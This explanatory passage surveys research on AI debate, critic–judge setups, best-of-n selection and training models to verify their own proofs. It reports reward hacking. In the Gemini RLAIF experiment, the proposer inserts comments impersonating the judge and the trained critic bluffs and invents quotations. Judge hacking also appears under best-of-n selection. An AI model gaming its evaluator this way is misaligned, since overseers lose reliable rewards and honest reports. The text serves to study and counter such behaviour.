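critic–judge gap = critic's macro-F1 − judge's macro-F1 when it reads only the answer

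In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly a better classifier than the judge. It was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair, so its classifications could barely improve the judge's in either.

Elasky and colleagues changed this gap directly by giving the first pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. They also tried a simpler prompt with the original judge. The table shows macro-F1 in points.

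| What the judge reads | Original judge | Original judge, simpler prompt | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Answer and the critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

With the stronger judge, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Debate worked as well as before, but the judge needed less help. With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt halved the gain to 7.3 points for a similar reason. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own checks, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject correct programs when it had no critic. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pair.

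The table also shows that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening speech. In the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A second proposer was no substitute for the critic. When the researchers gave the original judge two independent proposers, each defending its own answer, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

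### Whether the judge checks the objection

An accurate critic still can't help a judge that ignores or misreads its critique. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky and colleagues about the same experiments, describes a programming problem that asks for a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s as impossible only when it was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. A star has this total, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the n − 1 leaves is a subtree of size 1.

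Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the lower bound on the total and gave a failing input. The judge then derived the bound for itself, traced n = 3, s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5 but the program's test accepts the input, and rejected the program.

In another case, the gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that used a correct formula for n ≥ 1 but failed at n = 0. The critic identified this input. The judge wrote a table of checks whose n = 0 row described a special case that the code did not contain. When n is 0, the program skips its loop, leaves a variable at 1 and prints 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, although tracing a few lines would have confirmed it.

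The checking rates in the first table fit this explanation, since they fell sharply in the two pairs that didn't benefit. But those pairs also lacked a critic that was better than the judge, so five pairs can't show how much each condition matters. The rates also cover only correct verdicts. And a judge can appear to check an objection while accepting whatever the critic concludes. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

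Elasky and colleagues took this possibility more seriously when they rewrote the post in June 2026. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder questions, but they conclude that the judge was likely often just approving the critic's opinion. If so, the critic effectively decides the verdict, and a dishonest critic could mislead the judge as easily as an honest one helps it.

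These experiments didn't test a dishonest critic. The critic could agree with the proposer and had no stake in the verdict. One reader of the post objected that this makes it closer to a grading aid than an opponent, and also noted that macro-F1 can favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly. The researchers replied that plain accuracy rose by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in the three pairs that benefited.

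The rewritten post adds mathematics problems, on which debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. For one of those two, gpt-oss, the critic only undid the harm done by the proposer's defence. The judge scored 75.0 points when it read the answer alone, 68.2 after the defence and 74.6 after a full debate.

Judging may be harder when one side must argue for a false claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Their experiments involved 507 people, recruited so that roughly equal numbers held true and false beliefs about each subject. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single advocate, which argued for the true statement half the time,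 left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would have scored 50%, so people were still far from reliable after the debate.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Judges in these debates couldn't succeed by copying the critic's opinion, since each debater argued for its assigned side. This may be one reason the gains were less consistent than those Elasky and colleagues found, although the tasks and models also differed.

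### Selecting the answers that win

For training, the judge's accuracy matters less than its effect on the proposer. A judge that makes many mistakes can still improve the proposer if it usually scores correct answers above wrong ones. But optimisation also favours wrong answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called judge hacking.

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n to study this without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The resulting tree had 50,000 complete exchanges and took about 52,500 model calls, which cost around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

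Once the tree exists, the researchers can calculate what stronger or weaker selection would have chosen without generating anything more. They rank the N solutions from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). If best-of-n draws n solutions at random from this pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the best, the probability that it selects the solution of rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The proposer's accuracy is the total probability of selecting a correct solution.

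The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, so it selects for critiques that leave the solution with a low score. The solution's value is its average score under this selection, and the proposer selects among solutions by value. This is a limited version of the max-min game, in which each player's optimisation strength can vary separately. A rebuttal adds another layer of selection in the proposer's favour.

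The study used 28 questions from three sources. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 is an easier predecessor of the grid puzzles above, and miniF2F-Lean contains theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet had solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

Without a critic, stronger selection on LiveCodeBench made the judge more likely to accept the proposer's solutions even as fewer of those solutions were correct, which is direct evidence of judge hacking. On ARC-AGI-1, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge isn't always harmful. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and those it favoured were more often correct.

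Rebuttals raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on Lean. With rebuttals, the judge accepted the proposer's Lean proofs more often, which suggests that the replies persuaded it to dismiss valid objections. Giving the proposer as much extra thinking as the debate used led to lower accuracy than the debate on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worked better than the debate on Lean.

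Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to accuracy: proposers selected against a best-of-10 critic were about as accurate as those selected against an ordinary prompted critic. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive, partly because stronger selection relies on fewer of the sampled critiques, which makes the estimates noisier just as any effect should grow. Many questions may also have been too easy, since the ordinary critic already brought accuracy close to its ceiling on some of them. The proposer may also not have been optimised enough to start exploiting the ordinary critic, which is when a stronger critic should matter most.

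The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, optimising the critic helped because the better critiques included a counterexample. In one problem, the program had to calculate the average number of moves a random walk on a tree needs to visit every node. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample. In a weak critique, the critic tested a tree with a centre and two leaves, calculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula, which also gives 6, was right in that case. The judge scored the solution 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated the answer as 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the score fell to zero.

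The true answer for that tree is 5, because the first move reaches one leaf and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its arithmetic was wrong, and the judge accepted it anyway. The same judge might have accepted a miscalculated counterexample to a correct program just as readily.

This kind of mistake can make the strongest critique less useful than an average of several. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 after three separate critiques, and a correct solution scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.1 comes from a false objection that happens to convince the judge. The correct solution has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.3, but also the lower minimum, 0.1 against 0.2, so judging each solution by its strongest critique would select the wrong one. According to one analysis in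 a follow-up comment on the study, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging, and picking the strongest critique added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

Best-of-n also can't show everything that training would do. It chooses among answers the model already gives, separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can find a trick that fools the judge on many questions and make the model use it everywhere.

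### Training the proposer and critic against each other

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw that happen in a full training run at Google DeepMind. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If r is the share of votes in the proposer's favour, then

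proposer's reward = r  
critic's reward = 1 − r

One set of weights played both roles, and the judge saw only the finished text from each, not the private reasoning behind it. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy but kept it out of the reward, except in a comparison run where they trained directly on the key.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

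With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

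The critic also hacked the judge. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every exchange and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. The successful runs needed a penalty for critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. Even then, the critic often complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. Early in training it frequently conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict it, but they acknowledge that a word limit can also stop it from explaining a subtle error.

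In a commentary on the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable if its criticism improves the proposer's first answer, because users receive only that answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. This reasoning doesn't apply to a critic like CriticGPT, whose comments a person reads and acts on. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also admit that the critic's capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws don't inspire confidence.

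Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work on an easier set of mathematics problems. Debate training also made the proposer more accurate in that work, but judge hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Rebuttals made no difference with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, the critic bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer rebut the critic made the judge more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues got a different result, but their critics had no incentive to bluff, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

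The training run and the best-of-n study also point to different answers on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments with fixed critics, the proposer did no better than with no critic, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the two together is essential. Arcadia Alignment had found an ordinary prompted critic sufficient, but against a proposer under much weaker optimisation. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic helps at first but loses its value as the proposer learns what it misses. In Wu and colleagues' work on RLAC, frozen critics did expose fewer bugs with each round. Neither 2026 study tested this explanation directly.

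A further experiment suggests that the judge was limiting what the critic could learn. The researchers kept the proposer's solutions fixed and trained critics with the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions directly learned to do so accurately. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or its votes were noisy.

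Debate also made training slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, while the rest trained it to criticise. Both roles shared one set of weights, so learning one may have interfered with learning the other, but separate models would have needed twice the memory.

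## How is one model trained to write and check its own answers?

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, one set of weights learned both to solve problems and to criticize the solutions, with opposite rewards for the two roles. A developer can instead give the model the single goal of solving a problem and then judging its own solution accurately. The proposer then writes the critique itself. Prompting alone rarely achieves this on reasoning problems, so researchers train models to do it. Several methods rely on problems with known answers, but DeepSeek's proof system, DeepSeekMath-V2, had to work without an answer key.

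### Learning to fix a first attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini models to answer each question twice. After the first attempt, they used a fixed instruction to tell the model that its solution might contain an error and to ask for a corrected version. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The trained model reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which gives the correct remainder of 3.

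The simplest way to teach this is supervised fine-tuning on examples that each contain a wrong solution followed by a right one. Kumar and colleagues tried several versions of this method on competition mathematics problems. The table shows percentages of all problems.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
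| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model in the last row had stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which a model learns to give its best answer first and then changes little or nothing. They also found distribution shift. As the model trained on a fixed collection of errors, it became better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting the ones it now made itself.

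SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on attempts the model generates during training. The first stage rewards the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so the model has to learn to correct errors. The next stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. After training, the model's second attempt was about 4 points more accurate than its first, whereas the original model's second attempt was 11 points less accurate than its first.

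SCoRe trains a model to revise, but it doesn't ask for a written critique. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trained models with 7 billion parameters to write a solution, a critique of it and a correction. Each part earns its own reward, and the reward for the critique is

share of sampled corrections that reach the right answer − penalty

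The penalty is 1 if hand-written rules detect an invented claim in the critique, and 0 otherwise. "On-policy" means the training examples come from the current model. The researchers chose on-policy examples because critiques also suffered from distribution shift. After three rounds of training on collected critiques, a Qwen2.5 model had a critique accuracy of 32.5% on solutions from the previous round's model, but only 24.8% on its own.

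With on-policy training, the Qwen2.5 model averaged 78.4% accuracy across four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 73.9% for SCoRe. But as with CTRL, a critique that invents a fault in a correct solution can still receive the critique reward, unless one of the rules catches it.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to critique its solution as it writes it. After each reasoning step, the model writes a short assessment and marks the step 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The individual steps have no labels, so the critique reward depends only on whether the last mark correctly judges the final answer, as checked against the answer key. This reward trains only the critiques, while a reward for the right answer trains the whole response.

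After fine-tuning on example critiques, the model accepted almost every answer and caught 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning without the critique reward raised that to 21.2%, and adding the critique reward raised it to 42.6%. The share of right answers it accepted fell from 98.8% to 89.8% over the same training. The model still missed simple errors, such as a step that converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

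Writing the critiques didn't improve the answers. *Stepwise Think-Critique* reports an average accuracy of 48.4% with the critiques switched on and 48.5% with them switched off, both up from 41.2% before training. The critiques are still useful to a reader who wants to know which step to doubt, and the researchers estimate that the single model needs 28% less computation than the same model paired with a separate verifier of equal size.

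### Scoring proofs without an answer key

Shao and colleagues began with human judgement. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Provided that the verifier followed the required format, its reward was

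r_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

This reward has the same loophole as r_verdict, because it doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons. Suppose a proof should score 0 because it assumes the statement it is meant to prove. A verifier that scores it 0 but cites a nonexistent division by zero still gets the full reward.

To close the loophole, the researchers had experts score the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. It gives 0 if every fault in the analysis is invented and 0.5 if some are real and others aren't. To earn 1, an analysis must contain no invented faults, describe the proof accurately and give a score that fits the faults it found. The verifier's reward became

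r_verifier = r_score × r_meta

The verifier that invented the division by zero now earns 1 × 0 = 0.

The meta-verifier doesn't penalise the verifier for missing a fault. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. This keeps its task easier than the verifier's, because it only has to check objections the verifier has already raised. The other part of the reward, r_score, covers missed faults. It is 0 if the verifier scores a worthless proof as perfect.

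With meta-verification in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs kept out of training, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality also supplied part of the verifier's training reward, so some of the gain may reflect what the meta-verifier tends to score highly rather than better analyses.

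Other evidence suggests that models often reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares models' reviews of advanced proofs with experts' notes on where each proof fails. When only rejections with sound reasons counted, the share of flawed proofs that models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of flawed proofs for sound reasons.

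### A proof writer that grades itself

The proof writer, trained with the verifier's score as its reward, learned to improve a proof using the verifier's comments. But when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore required the writer to follow each proof with a self-analysis in the verifier's format, and they rewarded both parts:

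R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and q is the meta-verification score for the self-analysis. A response in the wrong format gets zero reward. The table shows the reward in six cases, assuming that the self-analysis reports nonexistent faults only when the proof is complete.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
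|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 (complete) | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor gaps) | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor gaps) | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 (failed) | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 (failed) | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A writer that reports that its proof fails gets a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the same proof succeeds gets nothing. The writer still gains little by submitting bad proofs and reporting that they are bad, because a complete proof that it correctly rates as complete earns more than four times as much. Its best strategy is to look for faults while writing, repair as many as it can, and report the rest. The prompt includes the scoring rules, so the writer can check a draft against the same standard the verifier applies.

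The formula also determines how sure the writer should be before it claims success. Suppose the verifier will score a proof either 1 or 0, and the writer puts the chance of a 1 at p. If it claims success, it earns p on average. If it reports failure and names real faults whenever the proof has failed, it earns

0.76p + 0.24(1 − p)

Claiming success gives a higher expected reward whenever p, the writer's estimate of the probability that its proof is right, is above one half. A writer may therefore give itself a score of 1 when p is only slightly above one half, so a single favourable self-assessment is weak evidence.

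### Combining the two roles

DeepSeek alternated between training the verifier and training the writer. In each round, the researchers improved the verifier first, then started the writer from the verifier's weights. The writer therefore already had some ability to check proofs when it began learning to write them.

From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. The researchers made this model by rejection fine-tuning, in which they sampled many outputs, discarded the poor ones and fine-tuned on the rest. By the end, one model could write proofs, find their faults and review its own critiques.

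The verifier had to keep learning because a better generator makes subtler mistakes. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested freezing the verifier in a different system that also trains a generator and a verifier. The frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved, and results were worse on all five benchmarks than when both kept learning.

New proofs also need new scores, and experts take longer to score them as the errors become harder to spot. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to speed up their work. They then noticed that the experts were mostly checking whether the reported faults were real, which a model could already do. This led to an automatic procedure:

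1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times, independently.
2. Several meta-verifications review each analysis that reports a fault, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported fault survives review, the proof receives a 1.
5. In any remaining case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

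In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human scoring. The researchers say its scores agreed well with experts' scores, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

Repeated checking can find faults that a single check usually misses. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses finds it is

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9%

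But if the verifier can't detect that kind of flaw, all 64 attempts will miss it, and the procedure will label the proof as perfect. The verifier will then train on that label.

### Competition results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the final model ran a large search in which it both wrote and checked proofs. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem. In each round, it took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a revision for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. The search continued until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

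Experts graded some of the results, and DeepSeek's own verifier graded the others.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
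| 91 problems at the level of China's national high school league | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | DeepSeek's verifier | Average score rose as the model made up to eight successive attempts |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. DeepSeek arranged the expert grading itself, so these aren't official contest scores, but they are much stronger evidence than the last two rows. The verifier that DeepSeek's writer was trained to satisfy also graded the tests in those two rows. GPT-5 and Gemini weren't trained to satisfy it, so the comparison probably favours DeepSeek.

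The expert grading also provides some evidence about how well the model assesses its own proofs. The proofs that experts accepted as full solutions had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model had usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

The search contributed a good deal to these scores. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeekMath-V2 without the search on IMO-ProofBench, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, and it earned 57.9% of the available marks. They also applied a version of DeepSeek's search to their own model, QED-Nano, which has only 4 billion parameters. The search raised its score from 40.0% to 54.0% but used 17 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

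### What later projects kept

Several projects in 2026 reused parts of DeepSeek's method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that runs nearly the same search, starting with 128 proofs and refining the best for up to eight rounds. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned QED-Nano on about 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. They did not try to repeat DeepSeek's training. They considered it expensive and hard to reproduce because it required human judgements at several stages and DeepSeek had not released the data.

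For reinforcement learning, they replaced the trained verifier with a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, which list the steps that earn marks and the errors that lose them, and a smaller model used them to score each proof from 0 to 7. The model being trained was rewarded only for its proof, not for an accurate self-analysis. An experienced evaluator who read a sample of the finished model's proofs found no clear sign that it had learned to exploit the automatic grader.

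NVIDIA also dropped the self-analysis reward in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which trained two specialised versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning on 414,890 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These included 236,360 verifications and 52,016 meta-verifications, but only 58,543 first attempts at proofs. The other version learned by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's reward, but with the weight on the proof score raised from 0.76 to 1 and the weight on the self-analysis reduced from 0.24 to 0.

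The system combined both versions with the original model. At IMO 2026, official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the others. The run took about 4,800 hours of computation on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and generated 2.3 billion tokens.

This result shows that a system can reach gold-medal level without a reward for self-analysis, but not whether the reward would have helped. DeepSeek introduced the reward because its model was too lenient when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response. NVIDIA's system checked proofs in separate requests, so it needed the reward less.

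Moshkov and colleagues also measured how well each version checks proofs. They selected 300 proofs, mostly difficult cases, and used the combined verdict of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as the correct answer. Each Nemotron version scored every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight scores were perfect.

| Version | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
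| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning on proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After fine-tuning on proofs and verifications | 4.5% | 69.1% |

Both forms of training made the model a stricter checker, even though the reinforcement learning had rewarded only writing proofs. Strictness helps in this kind of search because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, while a correct proof that the checker rejects stays in the pool and can still be chosen. NVIDIA therefore required 16 perfect scores, eight from each specialised version, which reduced the share of wrong proofs accepted to 1.1%.

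Some errors got past every check. One of the 25 proofs the system accepted relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample shows that its answer is wrong. All three versions of Nemotron had given it a perfect score all eight times. At IMO 2026, the system's verifier and the panel of outside models both estimated a total of about 32 points, 2 more than the official score. The whole difference came from the two problems the system had failed. The researchers attribute this to a blind spot that the models share.

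A blind spot like this would also distort DeepSeek's reward for honesty, because that reward compares the writer's self-assessment with the verifier's score. Suppose the verifier fails to detect a flaw in a proof and scores it 1. The writer earns the full reward of 1 if it also misses the flaw and gives its own proof a 1, but only 0.76 if it detects the flaw and gives the proof a 0.

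## How can a model keep the benefit of criticism after the critic is removed?

A model that writes a self-analysis, as DeepSeek's proof writer does, has to generate it for every answer. Training can instead aim to make the model's first answer account for what a critic would have pointed out. *Constitutional AI* did this by fine-tuning a model on its revised answers, but a revision may depend on information that only the critique provided.

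ALFWorld is a simulated house that a model explores by typing commands. One task is to put a hot potato in the fridge. Lin and colleagues, who tested their ICRL method in ALFWorld, show a model trained with GRPO failing this task. It searches the countertops, cabinets and drawers, but the potato is in the fridge. If a critic then wrote, "The potato is in the fridge. Heat it in the microwave before you put it back," the model would probably succeed on its next attempt.

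A developer could train on that successful attempt with the critique left in the prompt, but the model would then learn to follow advice that it won't receive later. If the developer deletes the critique, the model learns to produce the same actions from the task alone. It would then learn to use the microwave, which is right in every house, but also to look in the fridge first, which is wrong in a house where the potato is on a countertop. Only part of the attempt therefore belongs in π(y | q), the model's unaided distribution.

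A model can keep some of the benefit by imitating its own revised answers. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Qwen models on correct revisions that the models had written after reading critiques, then tested them without critiques on eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.0% before training, 34.3% after fine-tuning on its own correct first answers, and 35.2% after fine-tuning on the revisions. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53.2%, 54.8% and 59.5%. But ordinary GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no critiques, reached 41.2% and 63.8%, so critiques are worth using only if they improve on reinforcement learning alone.

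### Adding revisions to reinforcement learning

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail. After GRPO training, the Qwen2.5 model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. Zhang and colleagues gave it step-by-step critiques of these failures from GPT-4o, and it then corrected at least one answer on 55% of those questions. When they told it only that its solution was incorrect, it did so on 7%, and adding the correct final answer did no better. However, a full critique can contain much of the solution. In the paper's example, about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o outlines the correct method and states the result.

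Critique-GRPO uses critique-guided revisions in training. If none of the first attempts at a question is correct, the model revises them with the critiques in its prompt. Critique-GRPO then adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. Suppose four attempts fail and one revision succeeds, so the average reward is 0.2. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision has an advantage of +0.8 and each failure has −0.2.

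Training raises the probability of the revision given the question alone. It also gives extra weight to tokens in the revision that the model would rarely write without the critique, on the theory that these contain what it has yet to learn. The table shows how the Qwen2.5 model's average accuracy changed as the researchers added the parts of the method one by one.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
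|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | 42.7 |
| One random revision added to the group | 43.3 |
| Correct revisions preferred | 44.0 |
| Extra weight on unlikely tokens | 47.1 |

The revisions added little until the last change. The critique's advice also explains only part of the gain. When the critique was only the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect", the full method still reached 44.6%, achieving nearly half of the improvement from 42.7% to 47.1%. A second attempt at a question the model had failed apparently helped even without advice. Lengthening the critiques from an average of 700 tokens to about 2,100 lowered the result to 46.0%.

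Qwen3-8B learned about as well from its own critiques as from those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. It averaged 68.1% after training on its own critiques and 68.3% after training on GPT-4o's, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. On the AIME 2024 contest problems, the model trained on self-critiques stayed ahead of the GRPO model even when each had up to 256 attempts per problem. This suggests that it had learned to solve additional problems, not just to solve the same ones more reliably.

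### Training less on tokens that depend on the critique

ICRL, which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, takes nearly the opposite view of unlikely tokens. It also trains the critic, which uses the same weights as the solver (their name for the proposer) and differs only in its prompt. For each task, training runs eight sessions like this:

1. The solver attempts the task, and the session ends if it succeeds.
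2. After a failure, the critic reads the attempt and writes a few short tips. In one session, the solver had tried to cool an apple in the sink, and the critic told it to use the fridge.
3. The solver starts the task again with the tips in its prompt.
4. The critic earns a reward of 1 if this attempt succeeds. Otherwise, it earns the improvement in the solver's score, which is zero in tasks with no partial credit.

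The method allows more rounds, but Lin and colleagues stopped at this second attempt during training. Because the critic only comments on failures, it can't earn a reward for a false objection to a correct answer, as it could under CTRL. However, training needs a reliable test of success.

The shared weights learn from both the solver's attempts and the critic's tips, but GRPO compares each output only with others from the same role. With a shared baseline, a typical tip would look worse than a typical attempt because the critic works only on failed attempts. During training on ALFWorld, the solver's average reward rose from about 0.4 to above 0.9, and the critic's rose from about 0.26 to 0.6.

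To learn from a successful second attempt, ICRL deletes the tips from the prompt and multiplies the training signal for each token by a weight:

w = probability of the token without the critique / probability with the critique

Lin and colleagues cap the weight at 2 so that no token dominates the update. The table gives two invented examples from the potato task.

| Token in the successful attempt | Without the critique | With the critique | Weight |
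|---|---|---|---|
| "microwave", as the place to heat the potato | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| "fridge", as the first place to look | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The first token keeps three quarters of its training signal and the second keeps a fiftieth. We want this here because the potato's location was a hint about one house. But suppose the task is to write the averaging function, and the token is the "if" that begins the check for an empty list. A model that rarely writes this check might give "if" a probability of 0.01 without the critique and 0.50 with it, so the weight would again be 0.02. Training would barely reinforce the check, even though it is useful in every such function. The weight measures how much a token depended on the critique, not whether the lesson applies elsewhere.

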